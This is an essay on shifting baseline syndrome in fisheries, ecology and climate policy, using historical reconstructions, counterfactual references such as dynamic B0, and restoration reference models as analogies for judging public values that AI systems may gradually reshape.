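# Shifting Baselines in Ecology and Climate Policy as a Guide to Judging Public Values Shaped by AI

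## The shifting baseline idea and its use for public values

Shifting baseline syndrome is the loss of awareness of earlier conditions, which leads people to judge change from a later and usually poorer starting point. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term in 1995 in "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". In an interview for Mission Blue's *Shifting Baselines*, he described it as a one-page paper and one of his most cited. The underlying observation is older. In 1969, the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared modern landscapes with those of ancient peoples. Since Pauly's paper, ecologists and social scientists have applied the idea well beyond fisheries. It may also help with the newer problem of judging public values that AI systems may be changing even as developers build those systems to serve them. Public values here are what members of a society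 hold to be good, right or important, as shown in surveys, deliberation, law and conduct.

Pauly criticized his own profession, arguing that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the size of the stocks (fish populations that managers treat as single units) and the mix of species it found at the start of its career. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen further, and the newcomers take that lower level as their baseline. This can happen without anyone forgetting anything, because older scientists take their experience with them when they retire.

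Pauly's best-known illustration is a story about his colleague Villy Christensen's grandfather. In the 1920s the grandfather fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because he had no market for them. By the 1990s bluefin had largely gone from those waters, and a young biologist would have had no reason to think of them as missing. Pauly thought that such memories were good evidence and that fisheries science had no procedure for using them.

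In his account, shifting baselines lead scientists to underestimate the losses from overfishing and managers to choose the wrong target for recovery. He later illustrated the wrong target in The Solutions Journal with laws that require managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of, say, 20 years before, when it was already depleted compared with 50 years before. He also wrote that visitors to Alaska admire its bears and wolves without knowing that such numbers were once common in the rest of the United States, so they may be wary of plans to bring the animals back there.

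To see how large the error can be, suppose a fish stock falls at a steady rate to 10% of its original size over four careers of equal length. Each career then ends with about 56% of the fish it began with, since 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.1.

| Career | Stock at start | Stock at end | Loss within the career | Loss since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 56 | 44% | 44% |
| Second | 56 | 32 | 44% | 68% |
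| Third | 32 | 18 | 44% | 82% |
| Fourth | 18 | 10 | 44% | 90% |

Each scientist sees the stock fall by about 44%, so none of them sees the full 90% decline. If a career lasts 30 years, the stock shrinks by roughly 1.9% a year, which is easy to miss among good and bad seasons. Recovery targets also end up too low. A scientist in the fourth career who restores the stock to its level when she started work has brought it back to only 18% of its original size, and may well consider the recovery complete.

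In the example, each generation starts from nothing, which is too harsh on fisheries science as now practised. Most modern stock assessments either include the historical catch or estimate how depleted the stock already was when good data began. Old stories can also mislead managers badly. But the professional blind spot Pauly described did exist. In 2004 Julia Baum and Ransom Myers compared recent surveys in the Gulf of Mexico with catches by research vessels in the late 1950s. They concluded that the oceanic whitetip shark might have fallen to less than 1% of its earlier numbers. Researchers writing about the area's sharks had shown no sign of knowing that the species had ever been common there.

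Research published in the same year led psychologists to a similar idea. Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 children in grades 1, 3 and 5 in a poor Houston neighbourhood for *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995). Most of the children thought it morally wrong to pollute a waterway, usually because it harms people and much less often for the sake of nature itself. Kahn later noted that many of them knew what air pollution was but did not think Houston had it, although the city's air was among the dirtiest in the country. He called this environmental generational amnesia, meaning that children take the environment they grow up in as the normal one. The children's moral views about pollution were sound, but they had no cleaner city to compare Houston with.

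### Four errors about the past

People soon used "shifting baseline" loosely for any sort of forgetting. In "Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation" (2009), Sarah Papworth and colleagues defined the term more precisely with a table that separates four errors. The river in the right-hand column below is invented.

| Error | What people get wrong | A river that has lost most of its salmon |
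|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | Younger people do not know earlier conditions, because older people did not pass their experience on. | A young angler thinks ten salmon a season is normal. His grandmother used to catch a hundred. |
| Personal amnesia | People who lived through a change believe that present conditions always held. | The grandmother says that ten was always a usual season. |
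| Change blindness | People describe past conditions as if they still held. | She says that the river is full of salmon today. |
| Memory illusion | People remember a change that did not happen, or remember a real change wrongly. | She says that the trout have vanished as well, though counts of trout are steady. |

Only generational and personal amnesia are forms of the syndrome in Papworth's scheme. A person with change blindness has kept the old baseline but failed to update her picture of the present. A person with a memory illusion may see decline where none has occurred, the opposite of what Pauly feared. A researcher cannot tell from an interview alone which error someone is making. She also needs an independent record of what happened to the river, and Papworth and colleagues required such a record to identify the syndrome.

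That condition depends on distinguishing a change in the system from a change in people's idea of what is normal. Salmon can decline while everyone remembers the old numbers, and people's idea of a normal season can change while the number of salmon stays the same. The syndrome requires both to change together. The two changes are easy to distinguish for fish, at least in principle, because the fish exist outside people's heads. They are harder to distinguish for values, because people's values and their idea of what is normal are both in their heads.

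### Earlier uses for social norms

Two years before Pauly's paper, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then a US senator from New York, described a comparable drift in American standards of conduct. In *Defining Deviancy Down*, Moynihan (1993) began from the work of the sociologist Kai Erikson, who had studied crime in colonial Massachusetts and concluded that the number of offenders a community can "afford to recognize" stays roughly stable. That number depends on how many police, courts and cells the community has. Moynihan argued that when misconduct grows beyond it, the community redefines some of the misconduct as normal.

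He thought that some people did this with good intentions and others because they benefited. In the 1950s reformers began to move psychiatric patients out of state hospitals, and the number of adult residents in New York's state hospitals fell from 93,314 in 1955 to 11,363 in 1992. Planners had promised 2,000 community centres nationwide to care for such patients, but only about 482 received federal construction money. Many former patients ended up sleeping in doorways, and the public came to speak of them as people who lacked affordable housing. By contrast, Moynihan argued, interest groups drew money and prestige from the growth of single-parent families and had little reason to treat it as a problem. The case closest to Pauly's is murder. The St. Valentine's Day Massacre, in which seven gangsters were killed in Chicago in 1929, shocked the nation. By the early 1990s, according to the political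 scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Moynihan cites, Los Angeles had the equivalent every weekend, and triple murders made the bottom of an inside page.

The essay gives better evidence for the deaths than for the public's response to them. Moynihan's evidence that Americans had stopped minding is mostly newspaper layout and a letter from a judge. He also concedes that the country was building prisons very quickly and that members of Congress were competing to create new capital offences, which fits poorly with his claim that Americans had come to accept crime. His treatment of family life has a different weakness. The growth in single-parent households can be measured, but calling it a decline is a value judgement.

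He did see that a test was possible. Some researchers had suggested that children of divorced or single parents suffered mainly from the shame of being different. If so, the harm should have shrunk in the 1980s, as such families became common. Deborah Dawson of the National Institutes of Health looked for such a decline in 1991 and did not find one. Whatever one thinks of her subject, her method is useful here because she checked a change in norms against how the children were doing, which does not depend on the norms.

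Harald Welzer, a German social psychologist, adopted Pauly's term in *Climate Wars* (2008). He uses it to mean that people's perceptions and values change with their surroundings without their noticing. According to the German weekly Jungle World, he borrowed from ecology the finding that young fishers in the Gulf of California worried far less about dwindling stocks than their older colleagues did. But his main case is Germany after 1933. *Climate of conflict* (Royle, 2013), a review of the book for a Marxist journal, summarises his account of how the state excluded and oppressed Jews in steps, with harsher laws and propaganda each time, until some Germans accepted eight years later what would have been unthinkable at the start. Welzer expected climate change to shift Western norms in a similar way, as refugees arrive, governments tighten security and citizens get used to both.

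Eight years is too short for one generation to replace another, so the people who accepted the deportations were largely the adults of 1933. If Welzer is right, norms can drift through personal amnesia, or something close to it, much faster than Pauly's mechanism would allow.

Royle objects that psychology of this kind cannot explain why the Nazis rose in Germany and not elsewhere, or why they rose when they did. This is a fair objection to all arguments of this kind. For example, scientists' low expectations did not cause the tuna to disappear from the Kattegat. Shifting baselines can explain why a change meets so little resistance, but a separate explanation is needed for who or what is driving it.

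Welzer came closest to the subject of digital technology in 2013, in his foreword to *Wandel (v)erkennen* (2014), the sociologist Dietmar Rost's book on how people perceive change. In 1987 the West German government planned a census with questions about household members, occupations and use of transport. A broad protest movement opposed it, as did more than half the population, according to polls. The government cut back the questionnaire and made it anonymous. Welzer observed that a quarter of a century later, anyone with a mobile phone handed over more data every minute, under their own name, than the census-takers had ever wanted. He concluded that West Germans had become practically indifferent to something they had recently feared, without noticing the change in themselves.

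This example shows how hard it is to infer values from conduct. People who trade data for convenience may still care about privacy but find the alternatives too much trouble. They are also giving data to a shop or a search engine, whereas the protesters of 1987 were resisting the state. The same foreword opens with the summer of 2013, when news of mass surveillance by intelligence agencies shocked Germans more than other Europeans. Welzer attributes this to their experience of the Gestapo and the Stasi, which suggests that one old baseline had changed little.

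A shift in baseline is not bad in itself. Moynihan held that standards rise as well as fall. In The Solutions Journal, Pauly listed changes he was glad people had got used to. Hardly anyone now understands how they put up with smoke in enclosed public places. Few people in the West can imagine denying women and minorities the vote, or believing that a deity appointed kings. Emigrants' children may be better off for losing track of their ancestors' feuds. Pauly wanted people to forget the bad things from the past and remember the good ones again. That is reasonable, but it requires a way to tell them apart, which the idea of a shifting baseline does not supply.

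### The feedback problem with AI

None of these writers deals with AI, so the step from their cases to AI systems is an inference. The worry takes three steps to state:

1. Developers gather evidence of what people value, often by asking them to rate a system's answers, and tune the system to give the answers that people rate highly.
2. People use the system, read what it writes and act on its advice. Some of their views about what is good or normal change as a result.
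3. Developers gather fresh evidence for the next version. That evidence reflects the changed views, and the developers tune the new system to those.

An invented case parallels that of the fish stock. A company asks the public whether an assistant may write a letter of condolence that the user sends as their own. In the first survey, 20% see nothing wrong with it, and the company allows it for the few users who insist. Such letters become familiar, and the next survey finds 35% in favour, so the company relaxes the rule. Later surveys find 50% and then 65%. Each team of developers sees a shift of 15 points and a product in line with public opinion, but nobody is responsible for examining the total shift of 45 points.

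The usual check, comparing the system with current public opinion, is of little help here. A developer will find a good match at every round, whether the company moved the system towards the public or the system moved the public towards itself. Fisheries scientists did not have quite the same difficulty, because their idea of a healthy stock does not change the fish. New versions of AI systems also appear within months or a few years of each other. If a drift occurs, mostly the same people will live through all of it, as in Welzer's German case, so personal amnesia will matter at least as much as generational amnesia.

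The term "AI-shaped values" needs care because it implies a cause. It means public values that would differ if people had not used or been exposed to AI systems. Records of opinion from before and after AI came into use can show that values changed, but not that AI changed them. Views on letters of condolence, for example, might have moved by 45 points anyway, through fashion or a change in how people mourn. Experiments and surveys are needed to find out whether AI systems change values on a scale worth worrying about.

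### Baseline, reference state and limit

Much of the argument about shifting baseline syndrome confuses baselines, reference states and limits. A baseline is the state or period from which someone measures change, and choosing one does not imply that it was good. A reference state is the condition against which people judge a system healthy, damaged or restored. A limit is the amount of departure from a baseline that they judge acceptable. The West German polls of 1987 could serve as a baseline for attitudes to privacy. Treating those attitudes as a reference state would require a separate judgment that they were right, and setting a limit would require another about how far opinion may move before anyone should be concerned.

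Weather statistics show how a change of baseline alone can alter how unusual a warm year seems. Meteorologists compare each year with the average of a reference period, which they update from time to time. Höhler, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, describes an update that raised the reference mean temperature by more than 1 degree. A year 1.5 degrees above the old mean is then less than half a degree above the new one, so very warm years no longer stand out. She grants that the update makes sense, because the new period is closer to the climate that living people know. The measured temperatures did not change, and the statisticians made no judgement about how much warming is tolerable, but a reader who looks only at the departure from normal will be less worried.

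Ecologists and climate policymakers have had to choose baselines, reference states and limits in practice, and their work has produced four positions. The first is to reconstruct the past, as far as records allow, and judge the present against it. The second is to use a counterfactual reference, an estimate of what the same system would be like today without one particular pressure. The third is the usual approach in climate policy, where policymakers mostly agree on a dated zero point and debate limits separately. The fourth applies where a changed ecosystem has no historical equivalent and no practical way back. Some restoration ecologists then drop the past reference state and set goals for what they want from the ecosystem now. A fifth position objects to borrowing any of these for values. Critics who hold it argue that fish stocks grow or shrink, but values can also get better or worse,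 and there is no measure outside people's values for telling which has happened. They suspect that a reference state from the past would mainly protect the prejudices of people alive at the time.

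## Judging the present against a reconstructed past

Historical ecologists, who hold the first position, use old documents, pictures and remains to work out what ecosystems used to be like. Their main argument is that scientists began to monitor most ecosystems only in the twentieth century, after people had hunted, fished and cleared land for hundreds of years. If the largest losses came early, the monitoring data don't include them, and managers who take their reference state from those data are aiming for a depleted system.

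*Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (McClenachan, 2009) describes a review of the Keys' reef fish, covering 1979 to 1996, which found that several stocks had stayed at a constant low level throughout. On a graph that begins in 1979, such a stock looks stable. Jeremy Jackson, McClenachan's adviser at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, told Aguilera (2009) that managers had mistaken the coral reef of the 1980s for a pristine one, although most of the prized species had fallen to a small fraction of their original numbers long before.

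She also points to green turtles. Biologists who had followed a nesting population for at least 40 years always put it below 40% of its historical size, while estimates for populations followed for less time varied widely. This evidence is only suggestive, because biologists do not choose at random which beaches to watch for decades.

### Trophy photographs from Key West

Key West's "headboats" take up to 75 paying passengers to the reef for the day. When a boat returns, the crew hang the largest fish on a board at the dock, and passengers pose beside them. Charles Anderson, a professional photographer, took pictures of these boards from 1956 to 1985, and local archives kept them. McClenachan measured 865 fish in his pictures. In 2007 she photographed 410 more at the same docks, where the same two companies were still running trips.

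She measured each fish in the pictures against the display board, whose height was known because it had not changed. She then converted each length to a weight with a standard formula for the species.

| Period | Fish measured | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 424 | 91.7 cm |
| 1965–1979 | 400 | 90.0 cm |
| 1980–1985 | 41 | 59.5 cm |
| 2007 | 410 | 42.4 cm |

The average weight fell from 19.9 kg (standard error 1.5) to 2.3 kg (standard error 0.3), a drop of 88%. Most of the drop came from a change in species. In the late 1950s large groupers made up two-thirds of the weight on the boards, and by 2007 nearly three-quarters of the fish were snappers that averaged less than 40 cm long. Fish within most groups had not become smaller, but the average length of sharks fell from 195 cm to 91 cm. The 16 sharks in the earliest pictures included four hammerheads and three great whites,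 and neither appeared in the 2007 pictures.

Some of the change is due to the law. Regulators banned the harvest of goliath grouper in 1990 and Nassau grouper in 1997, so a boat in 2007 could not have displayed either species, however many there were. McClenachan repeated the analysis without the protected species and still found a clear decline.

Fisheries scientists usually adjust catch figures for fishing effort, because a crew that fishes longer can land more fish even if the sea holds no more. She could not do this with the photographs, so she relied on the trips being similar. The same companies ran them, they lasted a day or half a day, and the reefs were typically within an hour of the dock. This is enough to compare the size of the largest fish, but not to count the fish on the reef. The evidence is also thin for the early 1980s and missing for the next two decades, and photographers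 may be more likely to keep pictures from good days. These limitations don't seem enough to explain a nearly ninefold difference in weight.

The reef of 1956 was not pristine either. Commercial boats had fished its sharks heavily in the 1930s and 1940s, and its large groupers since at least the 1880s. The series starts in 1956 because the earliest surviving pictures date from that year.

McClenachan also found that passengers paid between $40 and $48 for a day's fishing, adjusted for inflation, throughout the half-century. Federal surveys from 1982 onwards show no drop in trips or in passengers per trip. She interprets this as a shifted baseline among anglers. She may be right, but she did not ask them what they thought a normal catch was, and they may have been paying for a day at sea with a chance of catching something.

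### Cod in nineteenth-century logbooks

*The history of ocean resources* (Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues, 2005) estimates the size of a whole stock from records that did allow a correction for effort. These were the daily logs of schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts, which fished for cod between 1852 and 1859 on the Scotian Shelf, a group of banks south of Nova Scotia.

They first considered whether the crews had any reason to lie. Fishermen were paid by the number of fish they landed, merchants bought the catch by dried weight, and a federal subsidy depended on the size of the vessel, so nobody gained much from a false entry. Skippers also exchanged news of their catches when they met at sea and wrote it down, so a historian with both vessels' logs can check one against the other.

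The team corrected for effort by dividing the number of cod in each catch by the days spent fishing and the vessel's tonnage. This catch rate fell by more than half in seven years. In June 1852 a crew of eight, using handlines with two hooks each, landed more than 1,000 cod in a day. In May 1859 another captain set 1,000 hooks and caught 130.

A falling catch rate can reveal how many fish there were at the start, provided that one knows how many the fleet has removed. Suppose a fleet takes a million fish and its catch rate halves. Half the stock has presumably gone, so there were about two million to begin with. In its simplest form the relation is

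I = k(N₀ − C)

where I is the catch rate, N₀ the number of fish at the start, C the number removed so far, and k the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. The model that Rosenberg and colleagues fitted gives older catches less weight, because some of those fish would have died by then anyway. It also assumes that young fish joined the stock as fast as others died of natural causes.

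The total catch was hard to estimate because most vessels' logs have not survived. The Beverly logs mention 1,313 vessels from other ports on the same grounds. The researchers traced 571 of these in registers, customs records and newspapers and found that they were about the same size as the Beverly schooners, averaging 81 tons against 78. They then assumed that three-quarters of the other vessels fished the Shelf all season and that each caught as much as a Beverly vessel.

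From this they estimated that the Shelf held 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852. The estimate for the early 2000s was less than 50,000 tonnes, about 4% as much, even though it covered a larger area and included young fish that the old hooks would have missed. Adult cod made up only about 3,000 tonnes of that, less than half of what 43 Beverly schooners caught in one season in 1855.

The team tested the estimate under different assumptions. Raising the natural death rate by half lowers the estimate to 947,000 tonnes. It falls by 26% if young fish joined the stock 25% faster than others died, and rises by 54% if they joined 25% more slowly. The range is therefore roughly 0.9 to 1.9 million tonnes, and even at the low end, the modern stock is only about 5% of the old one. Ransom Myers and colleagues had used data from the late twentieth century to calculate that the area could support 1.15 million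 tonnes of cod. The close agreement between two quite different methods is a good reason to take the estimate seriously.

The effect of climate is harder to account for. *Reconciling overfishing and climate change with stock dynamics of Atlantic cod* (2004) covers the cod off Newfoundland, farther north, from 1505 to 2004. Models in which fishing alone drove the stock fit its known history poorly. A model that included climate, and slower recovery when fish are few, fit much better and reproduced a decline during the cold of the mid to late nineteenth century. If cold was also reducing cod on the Scotian Shelf in the 1850s, the estimate for 1852 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that fishing caused the whole fall in catch rates. But 1852 would then also be a less reliable guide to what the same waters can support now.

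### Past losses in EU law

Legislators have to decide how much a past loss should count. The European Union's Nature Restoration Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2024/1991) commits member states to restoration measures on at least 20% of the EU's land and 20% of its sea by 2030, and in all ecosystems that need them by 2050. For listed habitat types, governments must act on 30% of the area in poor condition by 2030, 60% by 2040 and 90% by 2050.

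Governments must also re-establish habitats where they have disappeared, until each type reaches its "favourable reference area", the smallest area that would keep the habitat and its typical species viable in the long term. The definition does not refer to any date. When governments work out the area, they have to consider records of where the habitat used to occur and expected changes in climate, but they do not have to restore everything the records show. Suppose a country had 1,000 square kilometres of one kind of bog in 1900 and has 200 left. If its ecologists conclude that 300 would be enough for the bog to persist, the country has to re-establish only 100. Historical ecologists could fairly reply that viability is a much lower standard than a habitat's former extent.

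In some places, farmers created the ecological condition that the law protects. Certain grasslands and heaths survive only with mowing or grazing, and restoring them can mean felling the trees that have grown since that stopped. The European Union also excuses governments when a habitat deteriorates as a direct and unavoidable result of climate change.

Progress on the national plans has been slow. Governments had until 1 September 2026 to send drafts to the European Commission, and Eunews' *Twenty EU countries do not have a draft of the Nature Restoration Bill* (2026) counted seven that did: Austria, Bulgaria, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. France followed on 9 October. According to Vos Actualités' *66 700 hectares à restaurer en mer* (2026), its draft postpones action on free-flowing rivers until a revision in 2031, and for drained peatland it lists only 8,400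 hectares of projects that were already planned. Even Ireland, which met the deadline, gives a wide range for the area it expects to restore by 2050. The Irish Times' *Nature restoration plan seeks to reverse biodiversity decline in the State* (2026) reported in November that it was between 476 and 2,039 square kilometres.

The Commission will publish comments on each draft but will not formally approve the plans, according to the Romanian news site Gândul's *România, restantă în fața Comisiei Europene*. France and Ireland expect to finish their plans in September 2027. The older laws the regulation builds on may change in the meantime. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, objected in *EU Commission threatens nature laws despite heavy opposition* (2026) that the Commission's 2027 work programme reopens the question of revising the Birds and Habitats Directives.

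### Which past?

Anyone who wants a dated reference state has to justify the date. Rosenberg and colleagues started in 1852 because the Beverly logs begin then. A better reason for using that date is that it came before industrial fishing. But people had fished the Shelf commercially since at least 1539, and the team states that its figure does not describe an untouched sea.

The traditional baseline for land in North America is 1492, the last moment before Europeans began to change the continent. The geographer William Denevan disputed the idea behind this baseline in "The Pristine Myth" (1992). By 1492, Native Americans had burned, farmed and built on much of the land. After European diseases killed most of them, forest grew back over their fields, and Denevan argued that by 1750 the landscape looked wilder than it had in 1492.

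In "Re-wilding North America" (2005), Josh Donlan and colleagues proposed setting the baseline about 13,000 years ago, at the end of the Pleistocene, when the continent lost most of its large mammals. They thought human hunters were at least partly responsible, which would mean that much of the human damage was already very old by 1492. Animals still alive today evolved alongside the lost ones. The pronghorn, for example, runs far faster than any predator it now meets, perhaps because it once had to escape an American cheetah. Donlan and his colleagues suggested starting with large tortoises, horses and camels, and later releasing elephants, cheetahs and lions into big fenced reserves as substitutes for their extinct relatives.

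Dustin Rubenstein and colleagues replied in 2006 that an African elephant is not a mammoth, and that North American plants and animals had been changing for the 13,000 years since the mammoths died out. They warned that introduced animals might harm the species that live there now. They preferred to return surviving native species to places where people had wiped them out.

Choosing a baseline means judging which human actions to undo, so better evidence about the Pleistocene would not end the argument over which date to use. Someone who chooses 1492 counts European settlement as damage but leaves out the effects of earlier hunters, and someone who chooses 1852 for cod similarly leaves out three centuries of fishing under sail. Historical ecologists have no special authority over these judgements.

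They can reply that nobody has to choose only one date. With several, readers can see how much of a loss each starting point hides:

| Reference for Scotian Shelf cod | Estimated stock | Stock in the early 2000s as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before commercial fishing | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1852 | 1.26 million tonnes | About 4% |
| Peak in the 1980s | Nearly 300,000 tonnes | About 17% |

This answer describes the loss well and is also useful in practice. When New Englanders debated how to rebuild their own cod stocks, south of the Scotian Shelf, many wanted to count a return to the 1980s level as full recovery. On the Scotian Shelf, that level would have been less than a quarter of the 1852 stock. But officials who set a catch limit need a single target, and they can't get one from a table of dates alone.

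### When recovery looks abnormal

The choice of baseline date also matters when a population grows. In "Lifting baselines to address the consequences of conservation success" (2015), Joe Roman and colleagues described how people who grew up while a species was scarce can take scarcity as normal, so when protection works and the animals return, they seem too numerous or out of place. Grey seals in New England are an example. Massachusetts paid a bounty for dead seals until 1962, and Congress protected marine mammals ten years later. Seals have since returned to Cape Cod in large numbers, and some residents and fishermen consider them a plague and want a cull.

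Old records can correct the belief that having so many seals is unnatural, but they don't resolve the concerns of a fisherman who says that seals take fish from his nets, or a swimmer who worries about the sharks that follow them. Either could know how many seals there were in 1800 and still want fewer now. A lifted baseline explains why a recovery surprises people, but their objections to it may still be sound.

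### What the approach would require for public values

By inference, this method could also be applied to AI-shaped values, starting with dated evidence that does not depend on present memory. In the invented case of the AI-written condolence letters, a researcher would need records of what people wrote or said in 2021, rather than what they recall today. These could include survey answers, advice columns, or complaints about a politician whose staff wrote his condolences for him.

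She would then need an equivalent of the correction for effort. If a newspaper printed three readers' letters about insincere condolences in 1990 and thirty in 2025, more people may have come to object to them, or the paper may have started printing more letters. Her sources may also be selective, as the trophy boards were. Passengers posed with their best fish while the smaller ones lay in a pile below, and people who write to newspapers or answer surveys may likewise present only their most respectable opinions.

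Next she would have to choose a date. November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, may do if she is interested only in chatbots. But like 1956 in Key West, it is a late starting point, because social media companies had by then been using algorithms for more than a decade to choose what people read. If she counts those algorithms as AI systems, she needs a date from before they spread. Using both dates would help her see when opinion changed.

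Finally, she would need a reason besides its age to give the earlier opinion special weight. Part of the case for rebuilding cod to roughly its 1852 level is that the fishery was far more productive then. For the letters, she might argue that people in 2021 had formed their views on sincerity without the influence of a company that profited from changing them, though this is not quite true because greeting-card companies had been selling ready-made condolences for about a century.

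## Judging the present against the same system without the pressure

Even a perfect count of the cod on the Scotian Shelf in 1852 would not show how many the Shelf could support today, because the water has warmed since then. Some fisheries scientists and restoration ecologists therefore use a counterfactual reference, which is an estimate of what the system would be like today without a particular pressure. In a fishery that pressure is usually fishing, so they estimate how many fish there would be in today's warmer water if nobody had caught any.

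One reason for this comparison is fairness. Fish populations rise and fall for reasons unrelated to fishing, and sardines and anchovies off Peru, Namibia and South Africa do so on an enormous scale. Managers who expect a fleet to maintain the abundance of an unusually good decade may blame it for a decline caused by changing ocean currents. A more practical reason is that if the sea can no longer support the old numbers, even closing the fishery would not bring them back. *Implementation of dynamic reference points and harvest strategies* (Penney, Bessell-Browne and colleagues, 2024) describes several stocks off south-eastern Australia that have failed to recover to their targets despite large cuts in fishing.

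A counterfactual can also be a stricter standard than a fixed historical average. In the 1990s and early 2000s, unusually large numbers of young silver warehou, an Australian food fish, joined the stock. The stock grew sharply relative to its historical average. But an unfished stock would have grown too, and comparing the real stock with an unfished one removes most of the apparent improvement. Penney and colleagues conclude that the fleet was overfishing silver warehou between 1999 and 2006.

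### How dynamic B0 works

Unfished biomass, or B0, is the weight of fish a stock would have without fishing. Scientists usually count only fish old enough to spawn. "Static" B0 is a single figure that assumes average conditions never change. "Dynamic" B0 is a separate figure for each year, which scientists calculate in four steps:

1. They fit a model of the stock to records of catches, catch rates, and the ages and lengths of the fish. The model estimates how many young fish joined the stock each year, which fisheries scientists call recruitment.
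2. They compare each year's recruitment with the number of young that the model would expect from that many spawning adults. They treat the difference as a sign of how good or bad the year was for eggs and larvae.
3. They set the catch to zero in every year and run the model again from the start, with the same good and bad years.
4. They read off the weight of spawning fish in the year they are interested in.

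In the third step, the scientists assume each year was as good or bad for young fish as it was with fishing, but let the number of young change with the number of adults. Suppose the model predicted 10 million young in 2005 and 8 million arrived, which is 80% of the prediction. The run without fishing has more adults, so the model might predict 12 million. The scientists apply the same 80% and get 9.6 million.

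They then add up the fish of every age. In simplified form,

B₀(y) = Σₐ R(y − a) × S(a) × W(a)

where B₀(y) is dynamic B0 in year y, R(y − a) the number of young that the unfished run produced a years earlier, S(a) the share of them that escape natural death up to age a, and W(a) the average weight of spawning fish per survivor. Because the sum covers many ages, one bad year has little effect, but a long run of them gradually lowers the total.

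The choice between the two versions of B0 can decide whether a fishery stays open. Suppose a stock had 100,000 tonnes of spawning fish before anyone fished it. After years of poor conditions for larvae, an unfished stock would now have only 60,000 tonnes, and the real one has 30,000. Managers stop fishing when the stock falls below 40% of B0. The stock is at 30% if B0 is the original 100,000 tonnes, so the fishery closes, but at 50% if B0 is the 60,000 tonnes expected today without fishing, so it stays open.

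| Reference state | Unfished level | Actual stock | Share remaining | Against the 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static B0 | 100,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes | 30% | Below |
| Dynamic B0 | 60,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes | 50% | Above |

Both percentages are correct. The 50% is the better guide to what managers can achieve, since a ban on fishing would raise the stock to about 60,000 tonnes at most unless conditions improved. The 30% better measures how much of the stock has been lost, and a shortage harms the seals that eat these fish just as much when its cause is natural. Some people consulted by Penney and colleagues made a similar point, asking for stocks large enough to keep the whole ecosystem working. The researchers thought this sensible but replied that no current Australian limit has that purpose, and that nobody knows how many predatory fish an ecosystem needs.

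The eastern stock of jackass morwong, another Australian fish, is a real case of this kind. By 2017 it had fallen to 8% of its static B0, far below the Australian limit of 20%. Its dynamic B0 had also fallen, to 28% of static B0, so the stock was at roughly 29% of what it would have been without fishing. Redfish, from the same region, had fallen to 3% of static B0, and its share of dynamic B0 was about as low. Conditions in the sea had made little difference to redfish, so the method attributed its decline mainly to fishing.

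### Tuna in the western Pacific

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages waters that supplied about 54% of the world's tuna catch in 2024, has used dynamic B0 for about a decade. It defines the unfished level as the weight of spawning fish that would exist "in the same recent period" without fishing, and its limit is 20% of that level.

According to the 2025 assessment, skipjack, the species with the largest catch, was at about 51%, close to the commission's 50% target. Every three years the commission applies a rule that raises or lowers the permitted amount of fishing by up to 10%, depending on the health of the stock. South Pacific albacore was at about 48% in 2024. RNZ's *Management plan for albacore tuna agreed at Fisheries Commission* (2025) reported that members agreed a procedure in December 2025 that also ties albacore fishing to the stock's condition.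 Pita Ligaiula reported from the commission's meeting in Manila that bigeye was lower, at 35%.

The 51% for skipjack compares the stock with what it would be now without fishing. The stock could be more or less than half its size before industrial fishing, depending on how the ocean has changed. No one has observed the unfished level, so it comes entirely from the model, which the scientists revised for the 2025 assessment, including its estimates of natural deaths.

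### Reference models in restoration

Restoration ecologists seldom have a model that can rerun a whole forest's history without the damage, so they rely more on other places to build what they call a reference model. The third of eight principles in the Society for Ecological Restoration's *International Restoration Standards* (2024; second edition, as circulated by the US Bureau of Land Management) is that native reference ecosystems should inform restoration "while considering environmental change". The certification body ERS, in its *Reference Ecosystem Guidelines*, interprets the standards to mean that the model should show the condition expected on the site had it not been degraded, and adds that this condition is not historic.

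Suppose a mining company cleared a hillside in 1980, when 80% of its trees were spruce. Since then, a warmer climate has reduced spruce to 50% on the unmined hillsides nearby. Under a reference model, the target for the mined hillside would be about 50%. If the company replants to that level, it has repaired the loss of spruce it caused. The drop from 80% to 50% may also be a real loss, but judging the effect of warming would require a different counterfactual, with the mine but without the warming.

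SER Australasia, the society's regional branch, accepts as a reference either an actual site or a model that combines many sites with historical and predictive records, so ecologists may still use reconstructions of the past as part of the evidence. Local residents can supply some of this evidence. Mongabay's *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026) describes a project in an Indian elephant corridor, where restorers used residents' knowledge of 31 tree species and the best places to plant them.

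The society published a third edition in June 2026, which puts more emphasis on bringing about recovery than on avoiding harm and refines a five-star system for measuring a site's progress. Five stars mean that nearly all the causes of degradation have gone, and the society does not expect every project to get there. A two-star project on a badly damaged site may have been well worth doing. The reference model is therefore useful for measuring what is still missing, even where nobody plans to restore all of it.

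### How undisturbed is the reference site?

The method depends on finding places free of the pressure, and many regions have no such places. In "Setting expectations for the ecological condition of streams" (2006), John Stoddard and colleagues complained that ecologists used the term "reference condition" in several different senses, and they distinguished four. The table below uses an invented farmland stream with 9 species of mayfly, an insect that is sensitive to pollution. The numbers in the third column are also invented.

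| Condition | Meaning | Mayfly species expected | Score of a stream with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The condition at some chosen point in the past | 24 | 38% |
| Minimally disturbed | The condition without significant human disturbance | 20 | 45% |
| Best attainable | What the least disturbed sites would be like after a period of the best practicable management | 15 | 60% |
| Least disturbed | The best condition still found in today's landscape | 12 | 75% |

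Only the minimally disturbed condition is close to a counterfactual without human pressure, and even there Stoddard and his colleagues allowed for some airborne pollution, which reaches every stream. The least disturbed condition is much easier to measure, because an ecologist can sample the best streams in the region. But if every farmer there uses fertilizer, the best streams are polluted too. A stream with 9 mayfly species then scores 75%, and a reader who doesn't know which reference the ecologist used will think the stream has lost a quarter of its mayfly species when it has lost more than half.

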